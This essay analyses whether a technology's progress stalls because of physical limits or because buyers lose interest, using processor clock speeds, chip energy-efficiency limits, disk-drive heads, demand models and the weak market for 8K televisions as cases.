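Fixed voltages made faster chips hotter but did not set a maximum clock speed. Designers had also been adding to the heat. Horowitz and colleagues report that clock speed had been doubling with each manufacturing generation, although smaller transistors alone would have raised it only by a factor of 1.4. The extra speed came largely from splitting the work into shorter steps, and power per unit area rose about thirtyfold over roughly two decades. If both had used the same manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 would have been about 6 times as fast as its 1989 ancestor, the i486, but would have consumed 23 times as much power.

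In May 2004, Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its then-current Pentium 4, along with a related server chip called Jayhawk, and brought forward its dual-core processors instead (Burt, 2004, *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*). The company acknowledged that it had hit a "thermal wall", according to a New York Times story quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004). Tejas would reportedly have drawn about 100 watts, according to CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*. Later that year, Intel also dropped a heavily promoted 4 GHz Pentium 4. It planned to offer a 3.8 GHz chip with twice as much fast memory instead, according to the news report *Pentium 4 upgrade is scrapped by Intel*.

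Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, recalls a consensus estimate that processor clock speeds would reach 10 GHz by the 45 nm node. Processors at that node ran at 3 to 4 GHz, and mainstream processors still had not reached 10 GHz by 2026. By 2009 the industry's roadmap projected that the fastest clock speeds would at most double each decade, but they rose even more slowly. In 2024 Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 GHz, and only in short bursts on its best cores. That is about 63 percent faster than the 3.8 GHz chip of two decades earlier, or around 2.5 percent a year.

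Chips can run much faster with extra cooling. Overclockers, hobbyists who run processors above their rated speed, used liquid helium to run an AMD chip at 8.4 GHz in 2011 and an Intel chip at just over 9 GHz in 2022. Chips hold such speeds only for moments, and the records usually involve a carefully chosen chip with most of its cores switched off. Still, ordinary silicon can run at twice 4 GHz, so a law of nature can't be what capped clock speed at 4 GHz.

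The obstacle was the cost of removing heat. The National Research Council put the limit of air cooling at about 130 watts per chip, and even approaching that took massive heat sinks and fans. Refrigerating a chip reduces leakage, but the Council found that the cost and power required usually far exceed the gains. The Simons Foundation notes that water carries away about 4,000 times as much heat as the same volume of air, but water-cooled systems cost more, need more maintenance and do more damage when they fail.

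Each further gain in speed also takes more energy than the one before. In Horowitz and colleagues' calculations for a simple 90 nm circuit, a small gain in speed takes almost ten times as much extra energy at 1 volt as at 0.7 volts. This is typical of a limit that makes each further gain less worthwhile, though clock speed could still rise.

Like other cost limits, this one rose when buyers were willing to pay more. Nvidia's H100 uses up to 700 watts, more than five times the Council's figure for air cooling. The chip is very large, which spreads the heat, and it sold for about $30,000 in 2023, which easily covers better cooling. Its clock runs at only 1.83 GHz, and its speed comes from using that power to do many calculations at once.

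### Whether buyers had lost interest in speed

Intel's spokesman, however, said at the time that the cancellation of Tejas and Jayhawk had nothing to do with engineering or manufacturing difficulties, and that moving to two cores simply made more business sense, IT World Canada reported. Two articles gave this view some support. In November 2003, *Change of Pace* (Clark, 2003) described Intel's shift towards chips for laptops and wireless gadgets under a headline that said speed wasn't everything. The Economist (2004) took the cancellation of the 4 GHz Pentium as an admission that clock speed was no longer the best measure of a processor.

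These accounts are not strong evidence that buyers had stopped wanting faster single cores. A company has good reason to describe a technical setback as a business decision. Other reporting at the time, such as R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*, linked the cancellation to the difficulty of making high-frequency chips at 90 nm and to their power consumption. Buyers could also have still wanted better performance even if clock speed had become a poor measure of it.

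Intel's *Keynote Transcript* from September 2004 includes a forecast that microprocessor sales would reach a new peak that year. This rules out a general collapse in demand, but people can buy more processors without paying extra for faster ones.

Manufacturers switched from making single cores faster to selling chips with two cores. A second core helps only if software can divide its work between the cores, and much of the software in 2004 could not. A faster single core would have sped up existing programs without rewriting. If buyers no longer cared about speed, Intel could have kept selling the same chips at lower prices. Instead, the whole industry moved to a design that was harder for software to use, which suggests that the easier kind of improvement had become too expensive.

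Intel's chips show why it made sense to add cores instead of making a single core faster. According to the National Research Council, their power consumption had risen in proportion to performance^1.73, after allowing for better manufacturing. At that rate, doubling the speed of one core takes about 3.3 times the power. Adding a second identical core takes only twice the power, and it doubles the output if the work can be split evenly between them.

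Single-task speed also kept improving after clock speeds stalled, by 17 to 25 percent a year according to Flamm's figures. Designers achieved this by getting more work out of each clock cycle, which they would have had little reason to do if nobody valued faster single tasks. In 2011 the National Research Council still considered running single tasks as fast as possible an important goal.

The timing also suggests a physical limit rather than weak demand. Clock speeds stalled across the industry, in servers as well as home computers. It is unlikely that such different customers all became satisfied with existing speeds just as voltages stopped falling.

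Demand did affect how high clock speeds rose before they levelled off. People do not want to hold a hot phone, so phones are limited to a few watts, and laptop buyers care about battery life. If more people had been willing to pay for a large, noisy and power-hungry computer, clock speeds would probably have gone somewhat higher. The National Research Council described further increases as "questionable from an economic perspective", which is fair. Because of the voltage floor, higher speeds required more power and cooling, and few buyers valued the extra speed enough to accept that.

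### The distance to the laws of nature

Processors were nowhere near the best-known physical limit on computing when the clock stalled. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one. Thermodynamics does not let the lost disorder simply vanish, so it has to go into the surroundings as heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An experiment confirmed the principle in 2012, according to Markov.

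Switching a logic gate in a modern chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, according to figures collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). That is 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's minimum, which leaves room for 15 to 25 doublings of energy efficiency. An analyst who checked only this limit would have seen no reason for clock speeds to stall.

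Landauer's bound also applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible computer would preserve its inputs and could in principle use less energy. Markov reports that researchers built superconducting circuits of this kind, which ran at 4 degrees above absolute zero and dissipated less energy than the bound. Those circuits apparently did not scale to large sizes.

Markov surveyed many such limits and asked how tight each one was, meaning how closely a real machine could approach it. Most were very loose. Two calculations based on fundamental physics put the end of Moore's law 150 and 600 years away. The industry's own roadmap put it 10 to 20 years after 2014, for technological and economic reasons. Density growth has slowed markedly since 2020, so the roadmap has been a much better guide than the fundamental physics.

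Limits on communication are tighter. Light travels only about 6 centimetres during one clock cycle at 5 GHz, and signals in a chip's wires are far slower, so they can no longer cross a whole chip in one cycle. A 1988 result by David Fisher, cited by Markov, shows that this delay limits how much parallel processors can help. If a job takes T steps on one processor, then any number of processors spread across a flat surface will need at least about the cube root of T. Stacking them in three dimensions lowers this to the fourth root. For a job of a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the minimum is about 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a stack.

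Calculated limits can also turn out to be too strict. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and a standard optics formula gives the smallest spot that a lens can produce. For the lasers they used, which had a wavelength of 193 nm, that is about 69 nm, which should have ruled out the 45 nm node. Engineers learned to distort the stencil so that the blurred image came out in the right shape, and they used the same lasers down to the 14 nm node. The formula was correct, but it described the sharpness of a single spot, and manufacturers needed only the finished pattern to be right. Markov advises examining a limit's assumptions when progress comes up against it, because they often reveal a way around it.

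### An estimate for conventional chips

The most useful limit to calculate often lies between the laws of nature and today's engineering. Ho and colleagues estimated how energy-efficient conventional processors could become if designers optimised them as far as possible. They added up the two main uses of energy in a calculation:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance × voltage²)

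They chose a range of plausible values for each quantity. They assumed that a reliable switch needs at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about ten times Landauer's minimum, and perhaps as much as 10⁻¹⁸. A simple calculation on 4-bit numbers would take 30 to 3,000 switches, depending on how much supporting circuitry it needs. They then drew thousands of random combinations from these ranges to see how the answer varied.

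The central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Adjusted for precision, that is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, or 7.7 doublings. Efficiency in graphics and AI chips had been doubling about every 2.7 years, so at that pace the H100's successors would reach the limit in the mid-2040s. An estimate one standard deviation lower or higher would leave room for about a 40-fold or 1,000-fold improvement, moving the date to the late 2030s or about 2050.

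Landauer's bound alone would give a far more optimistic estimate. If an operation needs 30 switches and each uses only the minimum energy, the H100 could improve about 500,000-fold. Most of the difference comes from the extra energy that reliable switches need and from the wires. The capacitance of a given length of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, and shrinking the chip does little to reduce it.

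Voltage is again one of the biggest uncertainties. In theory, a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but other researchers have argued that a practical chip needs 200 or even 500. Ho and colleagues used a range of 100 to 600 millivolts. The energy used in the wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so this range alone changes the energy estimate by a factor of 36.

The estimated gap also depends on the adjustment for precision. Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of a calculation grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. If energy use grew in proportion to the number of bits, the gap between the H100 and the limit would be about 800-fold instead of 200-fold.

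The estimated limit applies only to chips that compute digitally with electric charge, discard the energy after each switch and keep memory separate from logic. A chip that broke one of these conditions might pass it. Specialising a chip for one task, which the estimate allows, can already save a lot of energy. In designs from around 2000, single-task chips were about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors, according to the National Research Council. Such a chip typically cost $20 million to $50 million to design, so only large markets could justify one.

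After chips reach a limit on energy efficiency, cheaper manufacturing could keep lowering the cost of computing for some time, because electricity is a small part of that cost. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's price. Eventually electricity would make up most of the cost of computing, which would then stop falling unless power became cheaper.

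### Whether progress slows gradually near a ceiling

Magnus Vinding argues that progress should slow steadily as a technology approaches its ceiling, rather than stop suddenly. Vinding's main example from computing is the performance of the world's top supercomputers, which began to fall behind its earlier trend between about 2010 and 2015. The fastest machine ended up roughly ten times slower than the trend from 1993 to 2013 predicted. Vinding considers this the kind of early slowdown one would expect if Moore's law were to end around 2025, as many people thought it would. The argument is part of a broader case against explosive economic growth, and Vinding treats each such trend as weak evidence on its own.

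If every gain makes the next one harder, returns to research will shrink well before they reach zero, as they do on a logistic curve.

Clock speed, by contrast, rose at full pace until the early 2000s and then almost stopped rising. One reason for the sudden change is that leakage, the underlying problem, grew exponentially from a tiny base. According to estimates cited by Ho and colleagues, leakage power was about 0.01 percent of switching power when transistors measured 1,000 nm and roughly 10 percent at 100 nm. For most of that time, it had no visible effect on chip speed.

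Designers also hid the approaching limit by letting chips use more power and dividing the work into ever shorter steps, which kept clock speeds on trend. Both methods reached their limits at about the same time. A chart of power consumption would have shown the problem building up for years, even while clock speed gave little warning.

Some technologies reach their limit in a single jump. The telegraph raised the speed of a message across an ocean from that of a ship to a large fraction of the speed of light, so there was no long period in which progress could slow as it neared the limit.

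The reverse argument, that a gradual slowdown means the ceiling is near, is even weaker. The energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. At the slower pace, it still improved more than 300-fold by 2023, and Ho and colleagues expected another 200-fold improvement. If efficiency had followed a logistic curve, the same slowdown would have put it at about 44 percent of its ceiling, with room for little more than one further doubling. Growth slowed because chipmakers lost the benefit of falling voltages, and it then settled at a lower rate.

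Vinding's expectation probably works best for measures that combine many components. A supercomputer's performance depends on transistors, memory, networks, power supplies and budgets, which are unlikely to hit their limits in the same year. When one stalls, improvements in the others can keep performance growing, though more slowly. A measure that depends on one variable, as clock speed depended on heat, can stop growing much more abruptly. A slowdown in supercomputers is also hard to attribute to physical limits, because their speed depends on government spending.

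### When firms disagree about the limit

Engineers at rival companies often place the same limit at different points. Clayton Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992) describes such a case in the disk-drive industry. A drive reads and writes data with a magnetic head, and a smaller, more precise head can fit more data on the disk. Manufacturers had long made heads from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. As ferrite seemed to approach its limit, they began developing thin-film heads, made by depositing layers of metal much as chipmakers build circuits. IBM introduced them in 1979.

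Some companies switched to thin-film heads early, while others kept refining ferrite heads and stored data far more densely with them than the early switchers had. Each company's progress with ferrite leveled off at a different point, so the material's properties alone could not explain the plateau. Christensen also found that the companies that switched early gained no strategic advantage over those that got more out of ferrite.

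Christensen suggested that a forecast that a technology is maturing may cause a lack of progress, rather than result from it. Managers who believe that ferrite is nearly exhausted move their engineers to something else, so ferrite stops improving at their company and the forecast looks correct. An analyst who relies on one company's opinion or performance chart could easily mistake this for a physical limit. It is safer to look at the best result any company has achieved, since the true limit must be at least that high, and to check whether the companies that reached a plateau were still paying engineers to get past it.

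## Estimating what further improvement is worth to buyers

An analyst also needs to find out whether buyers would still pay for better performance, regardless of how close a physical limit is. This depends on how their willingness to pay changes as performance rises.

### Two thresholds and a price

Adner and Levinthal's *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution* (2001) models technological progress from the buyers' side and describes each buyer by two numbers. The functionality threshold, F₀, is the lowest performance the buyer will accept at any price. A machinist who drills high-precision parts, for example, has no use for an imprecise drill press, however cheap it is. The other, P₀, is the most the buyer would pay for a product that only just meets the threshold.

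The two numbers need not go together. The first customers for Xerox machines made master plates for offset printing and were willing to pay for a crude machine, but ordinary offices needed a much more reliable one.

If a product's performance F is at least F₀, its benefit to the buyer is

B = F − F₀ + 1

and otherwise it is zero. The buyer weighs this benefit against the price P:

U = B^α × (1/P)^(1−α)

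Here U is the buyer's satisfaction and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on performance. The buyer refuses any deal that is worse than paying P₀ for a product that just meets the threshold. Such a product has B = 1, so the lowest acceptable satisfaction is (1/P₀)^(1−α). Setting U equal to this and solving for P gives the most the buyer would pay for a better product:

P = P₀ × B^(α/(1−α))

Adner and Levinthal set α at 0.2, which makes the exponent 0.25. A buyer with a P₀ of $4 would then pay $4.76 when B is 2, $5.66 when it is 4, $6.73 when it is 8 and $8.00 when it is 16.

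### Value per unit and value per doubling

Each doubling raises the price by 19 percent, so the first doubling adds $0.76 and the fourth adds $1.27. This buyer seems to be losing interest if we count in units instead, because going from 1 to 2 is worth $0.76, while each unit between 8 and 16 is worth only $0.16 on average.

Economists call the first pattern diminishing marginal utility. When a technology improves exponentially, its growth is a series of doublings, and a firm deciding whether to fund the next one considers the value of the whole doubling. Diminishing marginal utility therefore does not by itself mean that demand will eventually stop progress in such a technology.

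The results differ if the price follows a logarithmic curve, where each doubling of performance adds the same amount, or a bounded curve, where the price approaches a ceiling. The examples below use P = 4 + 0.75 × log₂(B) for the logarithmic curve and P = 5.50 − 1.50/B for the bounded one.

| Benefit B | Adner and Levinthal's formula | Logarithmic curve | Bounded curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
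| 2 | $4.76 | $4.75 | $4.75 |
| 4 | $5.66 | $5.50 | $5.13 |
| 8 | $6.73 | $6.25 | $5.31 |
| 16 | $8.00 | $7.00 | $5.41 |
| Value of the last doubling | $1.27 | $0.75 | $0.09 |

The three curves are almost identical for the first doubling, and on all three each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The value of a doubling shrinks towards zero only on the bounded curve, so a demand explanation for slower exponential growth needs a curve of this kind. On the other two, every doubling is worth at least as much to each buyer as the last. If firms stop paying for doublings that are still worth 75 cents per buyer, the reason must be something else, such as a rise in the cost of each doubling or a fall in the number of buyers.

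Buyers have limited incomes, so what they will pay for better performance has to level off somewhere. Under Adner and Levinthal's formula, a buyer would pay about a thousand times the starting amount after 40 doublings in performance. Finding out whether the real curve had already flattened at the level of performance where the technology slowed down helps show whether weak demand was the cause.

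B measures performance above the buyer's threshold, not performance itself. The two are equal only for a buyer whose threshold is 1. Suppose the threshold is 10 and P₀ is still $4. When performance doubles from 10 to 20, B rises from 1 to 11, and the buyer would pay $3.28 more. The next three doublings are worth $2.15, $2.17 and $2.41. The first is worth the most because it starts at the buyer's threshold, after which the values settle into the usual pattern. An analyst who saw only the first two figures might mistake the drop for saturation.

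In *Supply, demand, and technological progress*, Naik calls a similar idea "proportional desire". Someone who can buy x gigabytes of storage for a dollar would be really satisfied only with, say, 3x gigabytes, whatever x is. The incentive for each proportional improvement then stays constant, much as it does on the logarithmic curve. Naik thinks this is a bad description of how people behave and expects their appetite for further improvement to decline instead, which would suggest a bounded curve.

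The number of buyers matters as well as the value to each. In Naik's example, cutting the cost from $10 to $5 would still gain $1,500 from 300 buyers if they were all willing to pay $100, because the saving depends only on how many units the maker sells. Better performance is also worth more in a bigger market. On the bounded curve above, each doubling of performance is worth half as much as the one before, but this would be exactly offset if the market also doubled each time. A technology that is still reaching new customers can therefore keep improving at the same pace for a while after its existing customers have lost interest in further improvement.

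### Why competing firms improve products for satisfied buyers

Adner and Levinthal used their formula in a computer simulation with 100 buyers and two competing firms. The buyers' functionality thresholds ranged from 1 to 20 and their values of P₀ from 1 to 7. Both firms began with the same crude product, which had a performance of 2 and cost 4 to make. In each of 100 periods, a firm could work on a better product, on cheaper production, on one of three mixtures of the two, or on nothing. A full period of product work raised performance by 1 and the cost of each unit by 0.2. A full period of production work cut the unit cost by 5 percent. Each firm chose whatever would earn it the most in the next period, assuming that its rival changed nothing. In the results the paper shows, the firms charged 20 percent above cost.

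A typical run had three phases:

- Until period 12, the firms mostly improved performance, and the price rose. Many buyers still found the product too crude, so a better one brought in the most new customers.
- From period 12 to period 33, they mostly cut costs, and the price fell. This brought in people who found the product adequate but too expensive.
- After period 33, the price stayed roughly level while performance kept rising. Almost everyone was satisfied by then, and further improvements hardly changed how many people bought or what they were willing to pay.

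Adner and Levinthal repeated the simulation 50 times with new random buyers. The pattern was the same each time, although the phases varied in length. It also held when firms set the most profitable price.

The third phase makes it harder to attribute a slowdown to saturated demand. Satisfied buyers will pay very little extra for a better product, but they still choose it over a worse one at the same price. Each firm therefore expects to take customers from its rival by improving. If both improve, neither gains, but a firm that stopped would lose customers to the other.

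The price stays level because savings from production work offset the cost added by product work. Suppose a product costs 4 to make and a firm splits its effort equally between the two, with half the effort producing half the effect. The product work adds 0.1 to the cost, and the production work cuts it by 2.5 percent, which is also 0.1. Performance rises by half a unit, and the firm can charge the same price as before. Buyers get what Adner and Levinthal call "luxurious bargains", products that are better than they need at no extra cost.

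In the model, replacing the two firms with a monopolist stopped all innovation in period 50, because a monopolist with satisfied customers has no rival to take sales from. The model therefore predicts that saturation will halt progress only where competition is weak, as it arguably was among processor makers in the early 2010s.

The prediction assumes that firms pay nothing for research, only a slightly higher production cost, and that improvement never gets harder. Adner and Levinthal left out technical limits on purpose to isolate the effect of demand. If each improvement needed a costly research programme, two firms with satisfied customers might both cut back, since neither could recover the expense through higher prices.

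In the model, every buyer also returns to the market in every period. Adner and Levinthal acknowledge that if people bought once and never again, the third phase would not occur. In practice, owners of a satisfactory product can keep it longer. If they replace a computer every six years instead of every four, yearly sales to existing owners fall by a third. Firms then have fewer sales to compete for, so saturation can reduce research even in a competitive industry.

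In the model, product work adds a fixed amount to performance, so steady effort produces a falling percentage rate of improvement. The third phase shows that progress can continue when buyers are satisfied, but not that performance would keep doubling at regular intervals.

### The evidence from personal computers

Adner and Levinthal point to personal computers as an example of the third phase. Computing power more than quadrupled between 1992 and 1996, while the average price stayed at about $2,000. Video recorder prices were also fairly stable from 1990 to 1997, although manufacturers added new features every year.

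These price histories are weak support for the model, because Adner and Levinthal designed it to explain them. They also discuss another explanation for stable prices. New software such as Windows 95 needed more powerful machines, which raised the model's functionality threshold, so a computer that was good enough in 1992 was no longer good enough in 1996. People who paid $2,000 for four times the power may have badly needed it. Prices can therefore stay constant while performance rises, whether or not demand is saturated.

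In 1997, personal computers costing less than $1,000 appeared, and average prices fell substantially. Adner and Levinthal attribute this to the internet, which needed less computing power than existing uses and attracted buyers with less money. Their explanation is plausible, but the model did not predict the change because it assumes that buyers and their requirements stay the same.

The prediction about competition has better support. In *The Impact of Competition on Technology Adoption*, Copeland and Shapiro (2010) compared Apple, the only seller on its platform, with the many firms that sold IBM-compatible PCs. The PC makers adopted new technology more often, replaced their models sooner and cut prices faster during each model's life. In Copeland and Shapiro's model, competition is the main reason for these differences. However, Apple's customers were not typical computer buyers, so the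 comparison does not isolate the effect of competition.

*The Technological Conundrum*, a study of brand preferences in the PC market, found that technological advance can often lead to commoditization, in which buyers see rival brands as interchangeable. This would help explain why better machines did not sell for higher prices.

Olbina (2021), in *Technology cycles in the computer peripherals sector*, later set out to test Adner and Levinthal's theory on graphics cards for personal computers, noting that it rested on mathematical modelling and that management researchers had not tested it empirically. Graphics cards are a difficult case because game developers keep writing software that needs faster ones, so a flat price could again reflect rising requirements. Any test of the theory therefore has to measure buyers' requirements separately from their purchases.

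### The demand S-curve and overshoot

*A Demand-Based Perspective on Technology Life Cycles* (Adner, 2004) adds a demand S-curve to the technology S-curve, which shows how performance responds to research effort. The demand curve shows how much buyers value each level of performance. It is nearly flat while a product is too crude to use, steep while improvements make it useful to more people, and flat again once it does all that buyers want. Demand can therefore mature while the technology still has plenty of room to improve.

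Putting the two curves together shows what a firm earns from research:

extra value per unit of research = extra value per unit of performance × extra performance per unit of research

The return on research depends on the product of two factors, the slope of the demand curve and the slope of the technology curve. If either is close to zero, research stops paying. A company's accounts show only the product, so you can't tell from disappointing returns which curve has flattened.

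In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen made the stronger claim that companies often improve products faster than their customers' needs grow, and eventually offer more performance than most customers can use. Those customers then start to choose by other criteria, such as reliability, convenience or price. A cheaper product that used to be inadequate may now be good enough, and its makers can take the market from the established firms.

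If Christensen is right, buyers should respond to overshoot by no longer paying more for improvement on the old metric and starting to pay more for improvement on a different one. This makes his claim easier to test than a general statement that people have enough. But it is hard to measure how much performance customers can use. An analyst who infers it from what they bought will find overshoot whenever the best product sells worse than expected, whatever the reason.

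*The Mechanisms that Drive Disruptive Innovation*, a thesis, reports that few researchers have tried to test the theory of disruptive innovation with numbers. It fitted a model of buyers' choices to worldwide shipments of disk drives, and the model could estimate successive waves of new drive designs across mainframes, minicomputers, desktops and portable computers. The theory is therefore consistent with the sales record, but sales alone cannot show that the older drives had exceeded people's needs.

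### Display resolution

For most products, nobody knows at what point further improvement stops being worth anything to buyers. Screens are an exception, because the human eye limits how much detail anyone can see. Screen makers can add detail beyond that limit, but viewers gain nothing from it.

Vision scientists express resolution in pixels per degree, the number of pixels that fit into one degree of the field of view. Standard eye charts imply that a person with normal vision can resolve 60. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, measured the limit directly by sliding a screen towards and away from the viewer, which varied the resolution smoothly without resampling the image. Eighteen people looked at fine patterns and at text. On average they could see detail up to 94 pixels per degree in black and white, 89 in red and green and 53 in yellow and violet.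 Some reached 120.

The viewing distance at which a screen reaches the limit follows from simple geometry. If a screen of height H has N rows of pixels, then at distance D the centre of the picture has about

pixels per degree = 0.01745 × N × D/H

where 0.01745 is the number of radians in a degree. A 4K television has 2,160 rows and an 8K television has 4,320. Setting the left side to 94 gives a distance of about 2.5 screen heights for 4K and 1.25 for 8K. Beyond that distance, the average viewer would see no benefit from more pixels.

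| Screen | Rows | Distance at 60 pixels per degree | Distance at 94 pixels per degree | The same for a 65-inch screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HD | 1,080 | 3.2 heights | 5.0 heights | 4.0 m |
| 4K | 2,160 | 1.6 heights | 2.5 heights | 2.0 m |
| 8K | 4,320 | 0.8 heights | 1.25 heights | 1.0 m |

Someone who sits 2.5 metres from a 65-inch 4K television therefore already has slightly more detail than the average eye can resolve. For a 44-inch set at that distance, the University of Cambridge says that 4K and 8K add nothing over Quad HD, a format with 1,440 rows. This is consistent with the formula, which gives about 115 pixels per degree for Quad HD.

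Ashraf and colleagues conclude that 8K has little benefit beyond 1.3 screen heights, which is roughly the distance at which an 8K screen reaches the average viewer's limit. But a shopper would usually compare it with a 4K screen, which does not reach that limit until 2.5 screen heights. Between the two distances, an average viewer could still see some improvement from 8K, at least in very fine, high-contrast detail.

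The estimate depends heavily on the assumed limit of visual resolution. According to Display Daily's *The 8K TV Experiment Is Over*, the extra resolution was invisible on anything smaller than a 100-inch screen viewed from six feet, which roughly fits the old limit of 60 pixels per degree. If the limit is 94, the average viewer could see more detail than 4K provides on a 100-inch screen from up to three metres (about ten feet) away. Most living rooms would still gain nothing, but more households might benefit than the industry's rule of thumb implies.

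Very few people bought 8K televisions. In early 2019, the research firm IHS Markit forecast that yearly shipments would rise from 338,000 to about 3.7 million by 2021. Actual shipments in 2021 were a little over 350,000, or 0.15 percent of all televisions, according to Digital TV Europe's *Failure to launch for 8K claims Omdia* (2022). Samsung made about two-thirds of these sets and shipped 18 percent fewer than the year before. The research firm Omdia, as reported by DIGITIMES, put shipments at about 387,000 in 2022 and 214,000 in 2023, and expected 137,000 in 2025.

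TechInsights' *UHD TV Forecast Q1 2024* puts 8K shipments in 2023 at 409,000 sets, nearly twice Omdia's figure, and predicts that they will reach 20.7 million in 2029. Estimates from the research firm Counterpoint, cited in Tom's Guide's *The downfall of 8K TVs*, are closer to Omdia's. They show shipments peaking at 400,000 in 2022, then falling by 35 percent in 2023 and 45 percent in 2024. All three firms put 8K at a tiny share of the market.

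Manufacturers then abandoned 8K one by one. TCL released no new 8K models after 2021, and Sony had none in its 2025 range. In January 2026, LG Display confirmed that it had stopped making 8K panels. This left Samsung as the only major company still developing 8K televisions. The buying guide *After testing the best 8K TVs* (Frew, 2022; updated November 2026) recommended only one model, made by Samsung.

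TechRadar's *LG reportedly stops making 8K OLED panels* blames this retreat on high prices and a lack of compatible content. A technical limit can't explain it, because companies had built and sold 8K televisions for years, and LG said it was technically ready to start again if conditions improved.

It is harder to say how much of the weak demand came from the limits of the eye, because 8K sets had other drawbacks. There was virtually nothing to watch in 8K (Godwin, 2026, *Whatever happened to 8K TVs?*). Netflix, Prime Video and Disney+ all stopped at 4K. According to Display Daily, a two-hour film takes roughly 18 to 22 gigabytes in 4K and 45 to 55 in 8K, so the cost of delivering it doubles or triples. Even people who sat close enough to benefit had little reason to buy an 8K set, and streaming companies had little reason to serve so few owners. Tom's Guide reports that European limits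 on power consumption also forced manufacturers to make their 8K sets dimmer. This made the sets less attractive for a reason unrelated to resolution.

Judging by the measurements of the eye, a lack of 8K content was probably not the main obstacle for most homes. Even if streaming companies had offered plenty of 8K films, a household sitting 2.5 metres from a 65-inch screen would have seen almost no difference. Missing content may have been the main obstacle for people with very large screens, a growing group.

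Manufacturers made 4K standard even though many buyers could barely see that improvement either. At 2.5 metres, a 44-inch Full HD screen already gives 86 pixels per degree, just short of the average limit. By 2021 some 4K televisions cost less than $300, while 8K ones started at about $1,500, according to Deloitte's *State of 8K TV and the future of television resolution*. This fits Adner and Levinthal's third phase, in which competing firms include an improvement that satisfied buyers hardly value, as long as it adds little to the price. The extra pixels in 8K never became cheap enough for manufacturers to do the same with them.

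Televisions have kept improving in other ways. By 2026 manufacturers were competing on brightness, contrast and image processing, the shift we would expect from Christensen's account. A chart of pixels per television would show a plateau even though manufacturers were still spending money on better pictures.

Resolution is also far from saturated in virtual-reality headsets, whose screens sit close to the eye and fill much more of the view than a television does. Few headsets come close to even 60 pixels per degree, according to Road to VR's *Cambridge & Meta Study Raises the Bar for ‘Retinal Resolution’ in XR*. A headset that covered 100 degrees at 94 pixels per degree would need about 9,400 pixels across for each eye, more than the 7,680 of an 8K television. Improving the same metric can therefore be worth nothing to buyers of one product and a great deal to buyers of another.

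### Measuring willingness to pay

Analysts seldom have anything as precise as the limit of the eye, so they usually have to infer willingness to pay from one of four kinds of evidence.

The price premium of the top model is the most direct measure of what an improvement is worth to buyers, because they have actually paid it. If a phone with twice the storage costs $100 more and 20 percent of buyers choose it, about 20 percent value that doubling at $100 or more. If the premium stays at $100 through several doublings while the share of buyers choosing the top model falls to 5 percent, buyers probably value each doubling less than they did.

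The price premium for a top model is hard to interpret because top models usually differ from cheaper ones in several ways at once. An 8K television was often bigger and brighter than a cheap 4K one, so the gap between $1,500 and $300 reflected more than resolution. A high premium can also result from high production costs or demand among a few enthusiasts, and it doesn't measure what the improvement was worth to the majority who refused to pay it. The premium can fall because competition has reduced profit margins, even if buyers value the improvement as much as before.

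Upgrade intervals show how long people wait before they consider a new product worth its price. Gordon (2009), in *A Dynamic Model of Consumer Replacement Cycles in the PC Processor Industry*, models an owner who decides each period whether to keep or replace a processor, without knowing how good future chips will be or what they will cost. Gordon found that a model that considered only first purchases gave biased estimates of demand. A sale to an existing owner depends on how much better the new processor is than the old one, whereas a first-time buyer compares it with having none.

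Owners may replace a product less often because they are satisfied with it or because innovation has slowed, as with the PC figures from Intel's chief executive, but shortages and higher prices can have the same effect. Omdia expected PC shipments to fall by 12 percent in 2026, to 245 million, because of severe memory and storage supply problems. Many owners will have kept old computers that year, and an analyst who looked only at the age of those computers might wrongly conclude that their owners were satisfied.

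Unused capacity, such as half-empty disks, is a different kind of evidence because it shows how people use a product after buying it. *Post-Scarcity Leads to Technological Stagnation* (Rosenbauer, 2026) applies this argument to computing power. A consumer laptop can perform trillions of calculations per second, but a computer from thirty years ago could do most of what a text editor does just as well. Video games used to create demand for faster graphics, but Rosenbauer argues that they no longer do, partly because realistic artwork has become so expensive to produce. Large language models are the exception, as the first consumer application in decades with no visible limit to the hardware it can use.

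Buyers may value more capacity even when they rarely use all they have. A processor can sit mostly idle all day and still keep its owner waiting when a large file opens, and the owner might pay to shorten that wait. Heavy use can also overstate the value of more capacity, because a busy processor may be running wasteful programs rather than doing anything its owner values. Rosenbauer cites Wirth's law, the observation that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster.

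Surveys can ask about products that do not exist yet or that few people can afford. In 2014, Naik asked a few friends what they would pay for a one-terabyte flash drive, and their answers ranged from $45 to $85. At the time, $85 bought about 128 gigabytes, so none of them would have paid more for a terabyte than people were already paying for an eighth of the space. These answers don't show how much they valued the extra space, because Naik didn't establish what they would have paid for 128 gigabytes. If they would have paid only $20 for the smaller drive, they valued the larger one at more than twice as much.

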